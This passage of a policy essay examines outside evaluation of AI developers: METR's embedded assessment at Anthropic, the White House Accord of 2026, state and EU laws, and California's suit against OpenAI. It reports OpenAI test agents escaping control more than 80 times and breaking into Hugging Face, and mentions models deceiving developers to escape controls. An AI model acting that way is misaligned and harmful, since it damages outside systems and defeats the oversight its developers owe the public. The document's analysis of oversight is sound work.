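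Mowshowitz was more welcoming, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign and he considers all four organisations good choices. But he concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment, and noticed that OpenAI's announcement did not mention that commitment. OpenAI instead presented the assessments as support for an easier promise, the one it made under the White House Accord to have independent assessments.

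OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can seek statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are examining. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may see, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

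This reply is a fair defence of the pilot, but it doesn't defend Altman's promise. In September, when Anthropic had just made the same offer, he promised access like that of an ordinary OpenAI researcher, who can talk to a colleague without the company's permission and follow a problem from one project to the next. Anthropic's agreement with METR a month later showed that a developer could come much closer to that access. The pilot may still grow into what Altman described. If it does, the next agreements should drop the list of approved employees, because doing so would reveal no trade secret that the assessors could not already see in the code.

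### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most substantial findings so far come from an assessment that began before Amodei's pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, stressed that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). No report from the six-person team is known yet.

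METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' skills on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

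- Since October 2025 Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI added about 0.8 times the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR considered the 80% very uncertain, and it gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees thought that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la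 IA* (2026) explains that METR distrusted such quick answers, and that a faster individual does not mean an equally faster company.

Inside access improved this estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included models the public had not seen. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes the finding less likely to reflect what the team wanted to believe.

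But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. The evaluators also say that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

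McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because the redactions protect its commercial lead. A second independent team, with the same access and duty of secrecy, could test METR's interpretation without publishing the redacted details.

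On the same day, METR released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the new report alongside Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic promised its own report on where it stood. METR had thus used private evidence to question publicly how a company applied its own safety framework, and the company could not stop it. That would have been impossible under the informal pilots of a few years earlier.

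There is less evidence that the findings changed what Anthropic did. On 26 October, ten days before METR published, the company disclosed its plan to delay training its next model, so publication did not cause the delay. METR's questions over the previous two months might have contributed, but neither METR nor Anthropic has claimed this.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators send people in to spot dangerous bets before the public has to pay for them. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic report the comparison, which Anthropic admits is imperfect.

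The comparison holds for access. Both kinds of examiner sit near the people they examine, see records that never become public and return often enough to notice changes. They also face the same risk of capture.

METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and it breaks the law if it hides records from them. The regulator can also order the bank to change its practices. METR entered Anthropic by invitation and accepted a list of subjects it may not see. If the company ignores a warning, METR can do no more than publish its opinion. Bank examiners' findings usually stay confidential, however, and METR's right to publish partly makes up for its lack of power, as long as customers, investors or legislators react to what it writes.

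Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this small will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Banks get larger teams, whose members rotate and can draw on decades of practice. Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators as its models become more capable.

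Even bank examiners, who have real powers, can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve found in its own review that its supervisors had seen important weaknesses but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. An evaluator who finds a fault at an AI company has even less power to get it fixed.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

The best evidence on how an examiner's independence affects the results comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of removing this incentive to report low readings.

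They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed the rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Technicians returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements.
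4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technicians.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit.

The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the drop. The pollution limits had not changed, but the state regulator now received accurate readings and could punish the worst offenders. The experiment assigned factories to the groups at random, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the kind of factory that accepted honest audits. Such self-selection complicates the research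 on Responsible Care.

The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. In particular, it doesn't prove that moving the payment would have been enough without the repeated measurements.

If the same lesson applies to AI, these agreements solve only part of the problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report and used only free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use. Anthropic also says evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it for money. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, and goes further than ordinary financial auditing, where the client pays. It is not known whether OpenAI pays its four assessors. Goodfire is in the most delicate position, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it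 for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but Mowshowitz still thinks its task looks like contract work.

Evaluators that charge nothing still depend on AI companies for access. A strict evaluator risks losing the data, the interviews and the invitation to return, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat risked losing a fee. An organisation like METR can't do its most valuable work without that access. METR admitted that in the spring it had let minor unflattering claims drop, which shows that this pressure affects even an organisation that takes no money.

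Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and no one repeats the measurements. Under an arrangement closer to the one in Gujarat, developers would pay into a common fund. An independent body would assign evaluators from an approved list for a fixed term, and a company could not end that term early over a finding it disliked. A second team, with access to the redacted evidence, would re-examine a random sample of the conclusions.

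Such a scheme would be harder to run for AI than for chimney smoke. Gujarat had many auditors to draw on, while very few organisations could examine a frontier developer, and some of those already work with several of these companies. A technician can also check a smoke reading by repeating it in an afternoon, whereas two teams could both work carefully and still disagree about how much AI has accelerated research. The second team would therefore be most useful on questions with a definite answer, such as whether the company ran a promised test, whether its monitors covered a certain system, and whether a reported fix works.

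## The White House Accord of 2026 and the laws that make procedures compulsory

Before agreeing terms with their evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI promised the American government that they would use an outside auditor. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI), along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Trump himself. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to National Law Review, it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance.

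Amazon, Apple and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments to the White House but did not sign the Accord. xAI signed the Accord, though it had not made the 2023 commitments.

### Four layers and their deadlines

The Accord describes "four layers of controls and audits". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the Accord's text. CNA, a Singaporean news channel, cited a White House statement in reporting that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI.

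| Layer | Promise | Date | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How good the controls must be |
| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
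| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who may audit, by what methods, and who sees the report |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that faults are fixed | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious fault |

The deadlines are more precise than anything in the 2023 commitments, since an outsider can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor and who it is. But each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for its controls, so the auditor may start without knowing which standards the company has to meet. The board committee may review compliance with standards that are only days old.

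Even a finished standard might not be demanding. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. If a company decides to monitor one in ten of its agents' sessions and does so, the auditor could truthfully report that the control works, although nobody monitors the other nine. To judge whether one in ten is enough, the auditor would need a standard set by someone other than the company.

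The Accord also does not define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped to design its controls, or leave its worst risks out of the audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties and independent reviews of their work. Her company sells AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the Gujarat experiment gives good reason to take her objection seriously. Desai also doubts that one kind of firm can do the whole job, because technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and records.

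The companies may fill these gaps themselves. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report on the December meeting, they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal controls. The nuclear utilities also wrote their own standards, but a regulator could close their plants.

The auditor deadline may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside evaluators. If Nvidia or xAI named an auditor, that would be better evidence that the promise had an effect, because neither company appears in METR's spring review of the industry.

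The Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. It doesn't mention deceiving voters, flattering vulnerable users or making sexual images of real people, so a company could keep every promise in it and still release another sycophantic chatbot.

### What the law already requires

California, New York and the European Union already require large developers to do some of what is only promised in the Accord. The table compares their rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

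| Rule | Covers | Main duties | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Not required, but developers must disclose how they use outside assessors | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
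| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above similar thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | Expected in most cases under a voluntary code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
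| The Accord | Six signatories | Set up controls, a checking team and a board committee | Promised | None | First deadline 31 December 2026 |

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that companies write for themselves. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. This comes close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, but the state does not have to approve the framework first. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its pledge to pause.

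The AI Act is harder to avoid in this way because the Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply.

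The safety chapter is more specific about outside evaluation than the Accord. A developer that signs must have qualified, independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. But the developer still picks the evaluator, so the code doesn't remove the incentive that distorted the audits in Gujarat.

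The penalties also differ greatly. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be $1.2 billion. The American penalties could add up over several violations, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than the fine. But a single penalty under either state law would be little financial deterrent to a company that would gain a month's sales by skipping a required step.

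Two California bills introduced in 2025 address who may audit AI systems. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, but it would help developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injury or damage.

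SB 813 is therefore closer to a voluntary scheme that rewards developers with legal protection than to a compulsory audit. The reward could bring in companies that would ignore a mere promise. It would also give developers a reason to choose a lenient certifier, whose certificate would offer the same protection as a strict one's with less work. The scheme would depend on the state's willingness to withdraw a certifier's authority.

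### When a broken promise becomes a legal claim

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also have misled people about its conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. In general, a statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if no statute required the company to make it.

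The FTC's long dispute with Facebook shows how a promise can gain legal force in stages:

1. Facebook told its users that they could keep certain information private.
2. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of making some of that information public anyway.
3. Facebook settled and accepted an order, which became final in 2012. It had to run a privacy programme and have outsiders audit it regularly.
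4. The FTC later accused Facebook of breaking the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

Facebook chose to make the original promises, but the order added duties that the company could not drop at will. The case is also a warning about audits. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on tens of millions of users.

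The FTC or a state can most easily challenge a company's statements about present facts. If a company claims to monitor every test and does not, the statement is false. But if it says only that it will "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January, a missed meeting doesn't prove that it lied. The Accord's deadlines may therefore become easier to enforce once companies announce that they have met them. For example, the FTC or a state could challenge a company's claim to have an independent auditor if that auditor had designed the controls it was checking.

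But laws against deception can also put candid developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that publishes a detailed account of its safeguards gives prosecutors more statements to test than one that stays silent. Laws that require disclosure, such as SB 53, reduce this disadvantage because they don't let developers stay silent.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two kinds of claim. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies.

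The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably threatens the public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe tests. A state could bring this claim even against a developer that had never promised anything.

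The complaint mixes events that OpenAI has acknowledged with accusations that the state still has to prove.

| Point | Standing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI and outside investigators have confirmed it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests | The state attributes the figure to OpenAI; these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Allegation |
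| OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in | Allegation, though two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively |
| OpenAI broke California law | No court has ruled |

OpenAI's main public defence is that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes its spokesman, who also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Anthropic's models also reached outside systems, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. This may affect whether a court thinks the company took reasonable care, though it would not make a misleading statement by OpenAI true.

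SB 53 covers the break-in poorly, which may be why the state turned to older laws. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents can therefore attack another company without clearly triggering the duty to report.

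The financial penalty California seeks is small. It asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count many more violations, for instance by counting each misleading statement separately. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But an order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than the money. A judge might, for example, require OpenAI to isolate its tests and monitor every agent in them, and could hold the company in contempt if it disobeyed. OpenAI could then no longer relax those rules by rewriting its own policy.

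According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, a government with legal powers had received less inside information about the incidents than the METR and Redwood researchers who visited by invitation. A court can order OpenAI to produce more, but this takes time, and OpenAI's agents will keep changing in the meantime.

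### The federal inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over risks to consumers. According to an unnamed person cited in the Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and would probably look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control.

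In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing material, and content about privacy policies. These would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted at the start of October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, and no public finding is known since then.

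The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that Trump chose Ferguson and the director of national intelligence to lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, whose members later agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies. The task force began work in October by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

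Ferguson's two jobs could strengthen the Accord, because a company that misreports its progress would be misleading an official whose agency can investigate it. They could also weaken the inquiry, because an official who needs the companies' cooperation for the Accord to succeed may hesitate to accuse them of deception. This is the kind of sympathy that Ayres and Braithwaite's formula describes.

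### The companies' influence on the rules

The companies also helped shape the rules that apply to them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recounts that the administration completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models in early August 2026 but reportedly declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies discussed the framework at the White House that week, and that smaller developers were unhappy. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether a company follows it, and smaller developers may not know what the government will expect of them.

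The government also had power over the companies. In June it had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. A developer that had seen this happen to a competitor might well treat a "voluntary" framework as compulsory, so the August talks are poor evidence that the industry simply got what it wanted.

New York's RAISE Act is a clearer example of how a bill can weaken before it becomes law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final version cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and replaced the prohibition with duties modelled on SB 53.

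An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits starting in 2030, but the version that passed did not. Technology companies and investors lobbied on both bills, but this doesn't prove that they caused the changes. Hochul also had reason to avoid a separate set of rules for New York, and in December 2025 Trump had ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, began with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the Accord for the company. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Such spending can influence other legislators whether or not the target loses, because they can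 see that sponsoring a strict law might draw similar spending against them.

AI companies do not all want the same laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI had asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they took part in the European code or a federal safety agreement. The donation may have helped the case for stricter law, but it too gave a regulated company more say over who writes that law.

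AI companies can influence a state's laws without lobbying if the state's budget depends on them. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this funding is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. A governor who expects a law to drive those companies away therefore has a financial reason to soften it. This dependence does not rule out enforcement, since California's attorney general still sued OpenAI.

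### Do voluntary schemes delay law or prepare it?

A voluntary scheme can make legislation seem unnecessary. Morrison Foerster raised this possibility when the companies made their 2023 commitments. Three years later, the United States still had no general federal law on frontier safety. Duball read the Accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

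Research on environmental policy supports this worry. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) used surveys and experiments to show that even modest voluntary measures by companies can reduce support for stricter law. Answering a survey about pollution is different from voting on AI in Congress, but the mechanism is plausible in both cases, because a legislator who thinks a problem is already getting attention will spend time on something else.

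In 2025, OpenAI made a more direct attempt to substitute other commitments for state duties when it asked California to accept a federal safety agreement as compliance. If the state had agreed, a company could have satisfied the law with a document it had negotiated itself.

On the opposite reading, a voluntary scheme lets companies and governments try out procedures before the law requires them. Frontier developers first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish them. Safety frameworks then became part of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code. Legislators could see that companies were able to write them, and companies that already had one had less reason to oppose a requirement to write one.

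The Accord's signatories agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On the same day, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A statute would need some such definition to establish whom it covered. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, had already listed the White House commitments among the "building blocks" of a federal safety framework.

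Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes one of the blueprint's proposals as "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws. This could extend California's duties nationwide. It could also fix them at a level the largest developers already meet, especially if the federal law stopped states from going further. OpenAI published the proposal the same week Altman met congressional leaders, so Congress had a finished plan from one of the companies it would regulate while it was considering the subject.

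The order of events can't show whether voluntary promises speed up or delay legislation, because nobody can observe what legislatures would have done without them. Some evidence supports each view. Promises to write and publish safety frameworks became law in California within 16 months of the Seoul summit, but mandatory audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models dropped out of the state bills. Voluntary schemes may therefore speed up laws that compel what companies already do and slow down laws that would cost them more.

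If Congress copied the Accord's four layers without adding anything, the law would require companies to hire an auditor but still let them choose the auditor and the criteria it used. To go further, lawmakers would have to decide who may audit, who appoints and pays the auditors, what the controls must achieve, and which findings the public may read.
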